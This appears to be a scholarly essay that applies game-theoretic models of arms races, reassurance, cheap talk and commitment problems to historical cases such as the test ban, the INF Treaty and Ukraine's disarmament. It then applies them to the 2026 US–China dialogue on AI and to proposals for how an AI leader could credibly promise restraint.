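All of this depends on enforcement that the models assume. In a program game, the code a player shows must be the code that runs, and the player must be unable to overrule it. In the divorce, each lawyer must know the other's type, and neither may change type when a client gives new instructions. The shops need a newspaper or legal body to check that their advertisements fix definite prices and to hold them to what they printed. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their devices are mathematical constructions and may have no natural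 counterpart in real life. Two governments could publish the orders they gave their armed forces, but each could issue different orders the next day, and neither could easily prove to the other that it had not already done so.

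## How a rival shows that it would rather not race

A government can't easily prove what orders it has given, so its rival has to judge what it wants. Asking doesn't help much, because a government that plans to race while the other side holds back will claim to want mutual restraint, just like a government that really wants it. In 1935 Germany signed a naval accord that limited its fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's, though Hitler had no intention of keeping it. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, recount that the British found Hitler's real strength hard to assess but thought that trusting him was a chance worth taking.

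In the example, a player with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs has a strong temptation to mislead its rival. It gets 3.2 if the rival believes it and holds back, and 1.0 if the rival races. Even a stag-hunt player may have reason to mislead. If it has already decided to race out of fear, it gets 2.2 if the rival holds back and 1.0 if the rival races. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a player wants its rival to disarm whatever the player itself means to do.

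### A gesture that an exploiter would not copy

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) models how two such players could reassure each other through their actions. Each player is one of two types and knows only its own type. The sincere type has stag-hunt payoffs (T = 2.2 in the running example), and the exploiter has prisoner's-dilemma payoffs (T = 3.2). Before the main decision, each player can make a gesture that requires some sacrifice.

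A gesture can show that B is sincere only if an exploiter would lose more by making it than a sincere B would. Suppose B can persuade A to hold back by throwing away a sum of money. If A holds back, a sincere B gets 2.5 instead of 1.0, so it would pay up to 1.5. An exploiter gets 3.2 instead of 1.0, so it would pay up to 2.2. The exploiter would therefore pay any amount that a sincere B would.

A rival can show that it would rather not race by holding back in a trial round before the main one. Suppose the payoffs in the trial are k times those in the main round. Sincere players hold back in the trial, and exploiters race. In the main round, a sincere player holds back only if the other side held back in the trial. Let q be each side's initial confidence that the other is sincere. This pattern lasts only if neither type gains by imitating the other.

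An exploiter that fakes restraint in the trial gives up 0.7k if it meets a sincere player and 0.4k if it meets another exploiter. In return, it can exploit a sincere player in the main round, which is worth an extra 2.2. It won't bother to fake if

k[0.7q + 0.4(1 − q)] ≥ 2.2q.

A sincere player that holds back in the trial gains 0.3k at once and 1.5 in the main round if the other side is sincere too, and loses 0.4k if it isn't. It will take the risk if

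q(0.3k + 1.5) ≥ 0.4k(1 − q).

| Initial confidence that the other side is sincere | An exploiter fakes restraint if k is below | A sincere player holds back if k is no more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 0.96 | 1.15 |
| 30% | 1.35 | 2.37 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 15.00 |

At 20% confidence, a trial with the same stakes as the main round separates the two types. Two sincere players then enter the main round sure of each other, even though restraint without a trial would have required 57% confidence. At 10%, no trial works, because any stakes high enough to deter an exploiter would also deter a sincere player. This matches Kydd's central result, that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

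The table also shows that small gestures can be useless. At 30% confidence, if the trial is worth a tenth of the main round, an exploiter will forgo the small gain now for a large one later. Both types therefore hold back in the trial, and nobody learns anything from it.

A gesture can also change the exploiter's payoffs. If B scraps the equipment it would need to profit from A's restraint, its payoff from racing while A holds back (T) might fall from 3.2 to 2.4. B then prefers mutual restraint whatever its earlier motives, and A only has to check that the equipment is gone.

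Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. A government can't work out from these results how large a gesture has to be, because the size depends on the payoffs, and states don't have payoffs assigned to them as the players did.

### Osgood's plan of small steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed a programme of reassurance about forty years earlier. He called it "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction", or GRIT, and set it out in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side announces a small conciliatory step, explains its purpose and carries it out on schedule, whether or not the other side has promised anything. It invites a reply without demanding one, and keeps taking steps for a while even if no reply comes. The steps should be easy for the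 other side to check and come from different policy areas. None of them should weaken the first side's ability to retaliate. If the other side takes advantage, the first side responds just firmly enough to restore the earlier position.

GRIT improves on tit for tat by settling who goes first and by not letting one hostile or mistaken move start a feud. But by the arithmetic above, a step small enough to meet Osgood's safety rule and leave a country's deterrent intact may also be small enough for an exploiter to fake. Taking many small steps doesn't solve this by itself, because an exploiter also prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race (2.5 against 1.0) and can benefit from it until the stakes are high enough to make cheating worthwhile. A series of steps is more convincing if each one gives up something useful for cheating later.

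Psychologists tested the plan mostly with students playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Typically the experimenter controlled one player, which announced cooperative moves and then made them. Svenn Lindskold, who ran many of these experiments, reviewed the evidence in 1978 and judged that it broadly supported Osgood's rules, including the rule about announcing each step. The experiments are good evidence that people often reciprocate announced generosity, but they can't show that a government would, because the students played for small stakes and had no army or parliament to satisfy.

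### Kennedy and Gorbachev

On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and within two months the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) that the exchange of gestures that year supported an approach like Osgood's.

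The United States gave up little by making the pledge, because it had finished a large series of atmospheric tests only months before and could still test underground. If the Soviet Union had tested in the atmosphere, the United States would have detected the fallout and could have resumed its own tests. A president who meant to exploit Soviet restraint could have made the same pledge, so it was weak evidence of the president's motives. It may have mattered more as a first move, since it let both governments stop without arguing over who should go first.

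We also can't conclude from this case that the gesture caused the treaty. The Cuban Missile Crisis took place eight months before the speech, and Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that it took this crisis to drive home the threat of nuclear war. The two governments might have been frightened enough to reach the same treaty without the speech. The treaty didn't end the arms race either. Both sides went on testing underground, and the Soviet missile force grew quickly for the rest of the decade.

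Mikhail Gorbachev's gestures were larger, though his first one failed. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The United States dismissed the offer as propaganda and kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its tests in February 1987. That month he also dropped his demand that any deal on intermediate-range missiles come with limits on American missile defence. The resulting INF Treaty, signed in December 1987, abolished all Soviet and American ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and the Soviet government accepted inspections on its territory.

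These were real concessions, but Moscow could still hit the same European targets with its longer-range missiles. The treaty also bound both sides, so an American government could sign it without trusting Gorbachev much.

In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 men within two years without asking for anything in return. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with assault-landing and river-crossing units. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have needed these forces. The cuts therefore worked in both of the ways described above: an exploiter would have been reluctant to make them, and they made an attack harder whatever Gorbachev intended.

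Kydd applies his model to Gorbachev's strategy, and the 1988 cuts fit it better than any other step described here. But they don't prove that costly signals ended the Cold War. The Soviet economy was in trouble and the cuts saved money the government needed, so an exploiter would also have given up less by making them. Western leaders were also watching the Soviet army leave Afghanistan and the government loosen its control at home, so it is hard to say how much the troop cuts changed their minds.

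### When talk is enough

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, two players can sometimes avoid an otherwise certain race by exchanging messages, even though the messages don't directly change either player's payoff.

Each player decides whether to build a new weapon. Building costs a player c, which only that player knows. A player that builds alone gains m before paying for the weapon, and a player that holds back while the other builds loses d. In the earlier notation, C = 0, T = m − c, R = −c and S = −d. Players whose cost is below m build whatever the other does, and all other players are in a stag hunt.

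Even a few players who always build can lead all the others to build too. Suppose d is 10, m is 0.4, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. Then 5% of players always build. A player that faces a 5% risk of meeting one will build if its own cost is no more than 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 10, or 0.88, which brings the share of builders to 11%. As the risk rises, more players build, and the share climbs to 18%, 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%, including the 95% of players who would rather that nobody built.

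Baliga and Sjöström show that this always happens if F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of players whose cost is c or less. They call this the multiplier condition. It fails, and the fear stops spreading, if players with low costs are rare enough. The process also cannot start from fear on one side alone, so there is no contagion if everyone knows what one player prefers, which is an argument for making even one side's motives plain.

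Now let both players announce "dove" or "hawk" before they choose. It seems that everyone should say "dove", since everyone wants the other side to hold back. But players also want to avoid guessing wrong, and those in the middle of the range care about this most. In the equilibrium that Baliga and Sjöström construct, the messages sort the players as follows:

| Type | Message | What it does next |
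|---|---|---|
| Very tough (lowest costs) | Dove | Builds in every case |
| Fairly tough | Hawk | Holds back if the other also said "hawk", otherwise builds |
| Normal (highest costs) | Dove | Holds back if the other also said "dove", otherwise builds |

The very tough players lie and say "dove", hoping to catch a normal player off guard. The fairly tough players say "hawk" because they then know exactly what the other side will do. A normal player doesn't say "hawk" because that would lead it into more races. Since the fairly tough players have said "hawk", two players who have both said "dove" face a lower risk than before, and normal players are willing to take it.

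In the numerical example, 19% of players are very tough, 17% fairly tough and 64% normal. Without talk, both sides always build, but with talk both hold back 44% of the time, both build 32% of the time, and one builds while the other holds back 24% of the time. If m falls to 0.04, so that only 0.5% of players always build, both hold back 73% of the time. The chance of a race approaches zero as m does.

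This result depends on demanding conditions. The game must almost certainly be a stag hunt, because talk does nothing between players who both have prisoner's-dilemma payoffs. A large advantage from striking first tends to create such payoffs. Talk also can't help if the danger is a faulty warning system. And both players must expect the messages to be meaningful, since there is always another equilibrium in which neither listens.

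Some historical cases fit the pattern. Baliga and Sjöström class Hitler as an insincere dove and suggest that both sides in the 1963 test ban may have been sincere doves. To them, Reagan seems a fairly tough player who said "hawk", since he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. But they chose these cases to illustrate the types, and it is easy to assign a leader to a type once the outcome is known.

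### How domestic politics opens a negotiation

Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that doubts on both sides probably helped to produce the INF Treaty. The work opens with a meeting on 10 September 1987, when Reagan and his advisers gathered in a Miami hotel room to settle the remaining questions about the treaty. The advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Soviet officials had been studying Reagan's troubles, including his falling popularity and his party's losses in the 1986 elections.

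Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. She argues that governments rarely sign one when they are sure what the other side will do. They see no point in an agreement if they are sure the rival will cheat, and no need for one if they are sure it will hold back anyway. A change in the rival's domestic politics can make them less sure. Former enemies may then risk an agreement, but only with intrusive monitoring. Governments that used to trust each other may hedge by signing one with light reporting requirements.

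The trial-round table shows how her first path could work. At 10% confidence that the rival is sincere, no gesture can separate sincere rivals from exploiters. If an election or a new leader raises that confidence to 20%, a gesture can separate them, so a test is worth running even though the rival is still probably an exploiter. The theory would be stronger if it predicted which upheavals will make a state doubt that its rival is hostile and which will confirm that belief.

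Weisiger describes a more basic obstacle. Leaders worry that if they look too eager for an arms agreement, the other side will demand political concessions in exchange. A government that sincerely wants an agreement may therefore not say so.

### The US–China dialogue on AI

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations in September 2026, as a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. The White House used President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and promised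 the next exchange "by" November, while China's State Council used "AI" and promised it "in" November.

Neither text committed the US or China to any limit on what it builds. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said that both countries should keep AI under human control.

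Agreeing to the dialogue revealed very little by Kydd's test. A government that planned to race ahead while its rival relaxed would also have agreed, since talking requires almost no sacrifice and might show what the other side fears. Baliga and Sjöström's model offers little more reason for optimism. It requires each side to believe that the other would almost certainly prefer mutual restraint, but American officials were openly saying they meant to stay ahead.

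Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. In the same speech, reported in HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), he warned against illusions about their differences. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later.

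Bessent then announced the most specific understanding so far, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead. No written statement from the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's account of the meeting mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems. The same article says that Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

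An exploiter could easily make this promise too. Most governments would want a person to approve a major attack anyway, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither side has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

China gave up more on 24 November, when it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in chips and military equipment. It could easily have retaliated for the new American chip rules by letting the suspension expire, but chose not to for the time being. This is some evidence that China wanted to preserve the trade truce, but much weaker evidence that it would hold back on AI. A researcher at the Commerce Ministry said in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* that China still had many options and might yet act.

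Domestic politics was also changing, though not clearly in the way Vaynman's argument would need. The Republicans had just lost the midterm elections. That loss and a spying scandal around the chip company Nvidia strengthened calls in Washington for tougher measures, and restrictions tightened. Xi, who faces a leadership congress in 2027, had his own reasons to want calm and was patient.

The two armed forces also had more contact in November, meeting once to discuss crisis communication and once to discuss unsafe encounters at sea. In early December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China" and also insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). Colby may well have meant it, but after the new chip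 rules, Chinese officials had little reason to give his words much weight.

The incident channel could eventually carry a more informative signal, because a government that reports an accident at one of its own laboratories admits a failure and may reveal what its systems can do. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country might trigger an alert. He adds that both governments would first have to make their companies report such incidents and then agree on a threshold for passing them on. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Weisiger also warns that the more Americans emphasise the importance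 of a hotline, the more China can show resolve by not answering it.

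## Promises made to those who give up a weapon

Giving up a weapon for good in return for only a promise is a harder bargain than talks or small gestures, which leave both sides free to change their minds. At a summit in December 1994, Ukraine, which had inherited thousands of Soviet warheads, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a state without nuclear weapons. Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum at the same summit, promising to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

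### What the promises say

Diplomats sort such promises by what they require the promising state to do. A negative assurance is a promise not to do harm, such as "we will not attack you" or, more narrowly, "we will not use nuclear weapons against you". A positive assurance is a promise to help a victim of attack, though the help may be no more than a debate at the United Nations. A binding guarantee is a duty under a treaty to defend another state, like the one NATO members owe each other. Governments give negative assurances fairly freely but rarely give guarantees, because a guarantee may oblige them to fight.

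The United Nations' *Memorandum on Security Assurances* (1994) consists mostly of negative assurances. The three powers promise not to use force or economic coercion against Ukraine. They also promise not to use nuclear weapons against it unless it attacks them or their allies alongside a nuclear-armed state. Their only promise of help is to seek immediate Security Council action if Ukraine suffers or faces aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used". Russia, one of the three, has a veto in the Council. The four governments "will consult" if any question arises about the commitments, but the memorandum specifies no consequences for breaking them.

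The wording mattered to both sides. The English title uses "assurances", while the Russian and Ukrainian titles use words that mean "guarantees", and all three versions are equally valid. But the text obliges nobody to defend Ukraine. Euromaidan Press (2014) pointed out during the seizure of Crimea that it lacked the guarantees Ukraine had demanded.

### Why the stronger side reopens the bargain

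A promise to a disarmed state can fail even if its maker is sincere and everyone knows it. The standard explanation is what Fearon called a commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two states that fully know each other's motives and want to avoid war still can't reach a bargain if one of them will later have a reason to break it. This differs from the spiral model, in which states distrust each other because they can't see each other's motives.

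Fearon's main case is a state whose power is growing. Once it is stronger, it will demand better terms, and its neighbour will have to accept them. The neighbour can see this coming and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. He stresses that the neighbour fears the peace it will have to accept later, and need not expect an invasion.

A state that disarms causes the same shift in power by choice. Under the general condition in *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006), bargaining fails when the shift in power is larger than the surplus from peace, which is what the two sides have to share beyond what each could secure by fighting.

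Suppose A and B share benefits worth 100 a year, such as territory and trade. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of these benefits, and the winner would take the remaining 80 a year. While B has its weapon, each side has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40 a year from war. Peace gives them 20 a year more to share than war would. The table shows how disarmament changes B's position, depending on how much the weapon contributed to its chance of winning.

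| | B keeps the weapon | B disarms, and its chance of winning falls to 30% | B disarms, and its chance of winning falls to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's expected yearly payoff from war | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| A's expected yearly payoff from war | 40 | 56 | 64 |
| Most that A can credibly leave B | 60 | 44 | 36 |

A might promise B 50 a year if B disarms. In the last column, A could then get 64 by fighting, so it would not settle for 50. B can count on at most 36, less than the 40 it could have expected by fighting while still armed. By disarming, B loses 24 a year in bargaining power, which is more than the 20 that peace gives the two sides to share. If the weapon matters less, as in the middle column, B loses only 16 and a deal is possible. In this example, a deal becomes impossible once disarming lowers B's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points.

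Compensating B in advance helps only if B is impatient. A could let B have the whole 100 in the first year, but B could expect only 36 a year after that, 4 less than its war payoff. B would refuse this deal if it valued each year at more than about 94% of the one before. Even 36 a year is optimistic, because in Fearon's model the stronger side sets the terms, and here it would push B down to 16.

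Repeated play doesn't make the promise credible if the victim of a breach can't retaliate. Fearon compares states with large first-strike advantages to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but neither of whom can credibly promise not to shoot the other in the back. A disarmed state is in a similar position if it can't rebuild its weapon in time.

In these models the declining state goes to war. A state asked to disarm can also refuse, so the commitment problem will often appear as a failed negotiation. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns believed he would use them to press for more. Fearon suggests that Stalin's inability to commit to not doing so may have contributed to a costly war that both sides wished to avoid.

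The problem shrinks if disarmament makes peace more valuable. If the end of sanctions raised the yearly total from 100 to 112, A could credibly leave B about 40.3, just enough to make disarming worthwhile. Dismantling the arsenal in stages, with compensation at each stage, can also help. In another of Fearon's models, described by Powell, states bargain over territory that is itself a source of strength. They never fight if each concession shifts the odds of winning a war only slightly, but a sudden large shift can still cause one. The last stage of disarmament remains a problem, because a state with one usable warhead can deter an attacker far better than a state with none.

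### Five bargains

States have disarmed on very different terms. The table includes a general treaty as well as four individual cases, because most states without nuclear weapons rely on the treaty's promises alone.

| Case | What the state gave up | What others promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the NPT without nuclear weapons, from 1970 | The right to build them | Peaceful nuclear technology and talks on disarmament; from 1995, no nuclear attack | No nuclear attack on any member, but nuclear powers have attacked several with ordinary weapons |
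| South Africa, 1990–91 | Six finished bombs | Nothing specific | No attack, and a return to normal relations as apartheid ended |
| Ukraine, 1994 | About 1,900 strategic warheads, with their missiles and bombers | Respect for its borders, no use of force, compensation | Invasion by Russia in 2014 and 2022 |
| Libya, 2003 | Centrifuges, a bomb design, chemical weapons and longer-range missiles, but no finished nuclear weapon | Better relations with the United States and Britain | An end to most sanctions, then a NATO air campaign in 2011 during which rebels overthrew and killed Muammar Gaddafi |
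| Iran, 2015 | Most of its enriched uranium and about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, under limits that would expire | Relief from sanctions | American withdrawal in 2018, Israeli and American air strikes in 2025, and the return of UN sanctions |

The NPT contains no promise to protect anyone. In April 1995, as its members prepared to decide whether to make the treaty permanent, the five nuclear powers it recognises declared that they would not use nuclear weapons against members that had none. All but China made an exception for a state that attacks them in alliance with a nuclear power, much as the Budapest Memorandum does. The declarations cover only nuclear attack, so Russia's invasion of Ukraine with conventional weapons broke its Budapest promises but not its 1995 one.

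The promise to Ukraine was explicit and was plainly broken. Libya's case is harder to judge. Nobody had promised Gaddafi support against an uprising, and the governments that intervened had a Security Council resolution to protect civilians, so they could argue that they had kept their word. But North Korea's government concluded at the time that Libya had been tricked into giving up its means of defence.

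Iran's agreement failed because the American government changed, a possibility that the numerical example leaves out. The agreement did not leave Iran helpless, since Iran kept much of its equipment and all of its knowledge. The new American president withdrew while UN inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Jervis's observation that leaders cannot bind their successors fits this case better than a shift in power does.

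The agreement's penalties were also one-sided. Under a procedure called snapback, any participant could report a serious breach to the Security Council, and UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025. Iran had no comparable way to punish an American withdrawal. It could only respond by enriching uranium beyond the agreed limits, as it did from 2019, and doing so made a military attack more likely.

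### Could Ukraine have used the weapons?

The lesson of the Ukrainian case depends partly on whether Ukraine gave up a usable deterrent. Ukrainian territory held more than 4,500 nuclear weapons at the end of 1991, the third-largest arsenal in the world, according to *The Disintegration of the USSR*, a forum on Mariana Budjeryn's book *Inheriting the Bomb* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025). The short-range weapons had gone to Russia by May 1992, and the last strategic warheads followed in 1996.

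Ukraine could not simply have fired the nuclear weapons on its territory. According to an official American history quoted by the Cato Institute, nobody denied that the authority to launch remained in Moscow. Budjeryn agrees that Russia controlled the launch orders. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, asked for a device that would let him block a launch, but his specialists couldn't build one. Budjeryn writes that his veto depended on one general's willingness to consult him.

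At the time, however, Ukrainian officials told American diplomats that no missile would be launched from Ukraine without orders from both Kravchuk and Russia. Even under that arrangement, Kravchuk could have vetoed a launch but not ordered one alone.

It is less clear who physically possessed the warheads. Budjeryn suggests that a directorate of the Russian defence ministry controlled them in storage. Ukrainian officials told Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the negotiations, that only Ukrainian personnel guarded the warheads, and retired Russian officers later confirmed this to him. He also notes that accounts conflict on when the missile troops in Ukraine swore loyalty to the country.

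A state that holds a warhead may learn to use it. Time magazine reported that senior Russian officers believed Ukraine was trying to break the warheads' codes, especially those for cruise missiles and bombs carried by aircraft, and would need six months to a year. The officers had a reason to exaggerate, since their government wanted the West to put pressure on Ukraine. Even with the codes, Ukraine would have had to maintain the weapons, and Budjeryn points out in NTI's *Risky Business* that the country lacked the nuclear fuel cycle needed to sustain an independent programme.

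The evidence suggests that Ukraine had no working deterrent in the early 1990s but might have built a small one at great expense. Pifer thinks that if it had tried, it would have lost Western partnerships, aid and cheap credit while its economy was shrinking. Russia also had little reason to let it try. In the terms of the example, disarmament may have changed B's chances only slightly in 1994 but far more by 2014, because Ukraine would have had two decades to make the weapons work if it had kept them.

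Ukrainians did not think they were giving up their safety along with the weapons. Lawfare's *Ukraine's Nuclear Moment* describes how the independence movement saw weapons under Moscow's command as an obstacle to real sovereignty. Budjeryn found no widespread fear in Kyiv of a major Russian war. Ukraine also received reactor fuel in exchange for the uranium in its warheads, and American money to dismantle missiles and bombers. Some Ukrainians argue that it could have held out for more, and The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Inheriting the Bomb* cites a book by Yuri Kostenko as a strong version of that argument.

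### Disarmed states that nobody attacked

Debates about disarmament focus on Ukraine, Libya and Iran because violence followed in each, which makes giving up a weapon look more dangerous than the wider record suggests. Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up Soviet weapons in return for memoranda nearly identical to Ukraine's, and Russia has invaded neither. Sweden, Brazil and Argentina ended their nuclear efforts and were not attacked for it. Few people write about these cases because nothing dramatic happened afterwards.

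Cases where a state disarmed and stayed safe can mislead too. South Africa disarmed when its border wars were ending and no strong enemy threatened it, and Belarus became a close ally of Russia, so their safety is little evidence of whether promises work. To measure the effect of disarmament, we would need to know how each state would have fared if it had kept its weapon or program, including the risk that others would attack to stop it from finishing a weapon. We would also have to count nuclear-armed states that were attacked anyway, such as Israel in 1973 and Britain in the Falklands in 1982. Shaw (2023), in *Ukrainian Nuclear Disarmament*, concludes from Budjeryn's book that nuclear decisions have many causes, which is a good reason not to base a general rule on one country.

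The record does support the narrower conclusion that, where a promise failed, the disarmed state could not impose a punishment nearly as large as what the promiser expected to gain by breaking it. Leaders of other states have noticed this, however such promises turn out on average.

### What an AI leader could pay for restraint

A country that leads in AI may want others to stay out of the race for the most advanced systems. Those countries would be giving up a capability before they had it, and each year of restraint would leave them less able to catch up. In return, the leader could offer them money, technology, or limits on how it uses its own systems.

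In *The IAEA Solution*, a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stafford and Trager (2022) use a mathematical model to compare the first two offers. In their model, a leader and a follower build up knowledge through research, which is expensive and sometimes causes accidents that harm both. At some unknown point, a discovery produces "transformative AI", which brings its discoverer a lasting gain and the other side a lasting loss.

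Paying the follower to stay out of the race can fail because the leader's advantage grows while the follower stays out. Eventually the follower is too far behind to race, and the leader has no more reason to pay. A follower that foresees this will start racing shortly before that point. The leader foresees that move and stops paying sooner. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so the deal fails from the start. Payments can still work in some versions of the model, for example when discoveries are so rare that the follower would be paid for a long time.

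Sharing technology avoids the unravelling. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays the same and the follower can always go back to racing. If either side cheats, both race. Fearon noticed a similar logic in older diplomacy, where a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some too, so that they had less reason to attack it.

This bargain works only if the gap between leader and follower is the right size. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, a follower one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. A leader three or more discoveries ahead would rather stop sharing, because it no longer fears the follower, so the bargain works only when the gap is two. When they reduce the loser's yearly loss from 4 to 1, no gap works, because even a close race no longer worries the leader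 enough to keep it sharing. Higher stakes can therefore make this bargain easier to sustain.

These numbers show that such a deal is possible in principle. They can't show how large a gap real governments would accept, since nobody can count AI discoveries in equal units, and the draft doesn't address that question. It does relax the assumption that each side sees what the other is doing. The deal sometimes holds even if the follower can do research in secret, mainly when transformative AI is far off or accidents are very harmful. It can also hold if the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, provided the leader shares something on a fixed schedule. A run of bad luck may then leave the leader with nothing to share, and the follower can't tell this from cheating.

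Stafford and Trager's real-world example of such a bargain is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The first American and Soviet proposals would only have banned the spread of nuclear weapons. States without them objected, including several that American intelligence thought could build a bomb within a decade. The final treaty added a duty to share peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

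It is uncertain how much of this the trade explains. Alliances with nuclear powers also gave many states a reason to hold back. The historian Dane Swango argues that the treaty was not a trade at all, because when the United States ratified it, the country had not committed to providing assistance, and it also shared technology with states outside the treaty. Some studies find that civilian assistance makes a state more likely to seek the bomb, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes a state less likely to do so.

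This problem would be worse in an AI agreement. Inspectors can measure uranium and check whether a reactor's fuel is being diverted, but a general AI system that is good at chemistry or programming may be useful for weapons without any further work. The leader could instead let other countries use its systems without showing them how to build their own. This would be safer for the leader, but as with the cash payments, the leader could cut off access once the follower had fallen too far behind to object.

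Even a successful trade covers only the period before the breakthrough and doesn't limit what the leader does after winning. In the model, the leader keeps its final discovery to itself, the follower takes a loss in every later round, and neither can do anything more. The follower accepts the trade because the shared technology makes losing less bad.

### Promising not to use the advantage

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. They aim to make a preventive attack on the United States less likely. They assume only that rivals may fear that AI will give a country such overwhelming power, not that it will do so.

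A promise to those who give up a weapon has to hold even if the country that made it changes. A penalty for breaking the promise may look heavy today but be trivial once AI has made that country far richer and stronger. A new government may also take over, or power may change the people in the current one.

Public promises are a weak remedy because they work only if the penalty for breaking them is big enough to change what an aggressive government wants to do. Suppose an aggressive government values dominance at 50, a restrained one values it at nothing, and either would lose 10 in reputation by breaking a promise. The aggressive government would make the promise, wait until it was dominant, and then break it for a net gain of 40. If the penalty were 60, it would keep its word. Both types of government would make the same promise in either case, so rivals learn nothing about motives from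 hearing it.

Damage to a country's reputation is unlikely to be that large a penalty. Patell and Guest point out that American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seems to gain from it. Other countries normally punish a broken promise by cooperating less in the future, but a dominant power might not need their cooperation. Spending money now to prove good faith doesn't help either, because an exploiter would gladly spend as much, as in Kydd's model.

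Some of the proposals would change the AI systems themselves. A developer could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, the document that sets out how a system should behave. This is easy to do and might be a useful signal, but users often get systems to do what their developers tried to prevent, and a developer with access to the model can retrain it. A stronger version would ensure that no American system could help subjugate another state. Rivals would then need proof that no secret system existed. The guarantee would also have to cover any technology the systems helped invent and every later system they helped build.

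Other proposals rely on American law. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The existing rules have large gaps. In 2011 the government argued that its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities", so the usual 60-day limit did not apply. The Trump administration says it needed no approval for the 2025 strikes on Iran. One reform bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. An attack by AI-enabled weapons might not meet that definition, because it could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Better laws would slow a government down, but a rival could rely on them only if it trusted the political system it fears.

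The more speculative mechanisms try to create penalties that don't depend on trust. In an escrow arrangement, the United States would house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. In the earlier example, a disarmed B could count on only 36. If losing the chips reduced A's payoff by 10 a year, A would get 54 from war instead of 64. A could then credibly promise to leave B 46, and disarmament would be worthwhile. But if AI made A certain to win a war that destroyed nothing, losing the chips would have to reduce A's payoff by at least 40 a year, and A might be strong enough to take them back.

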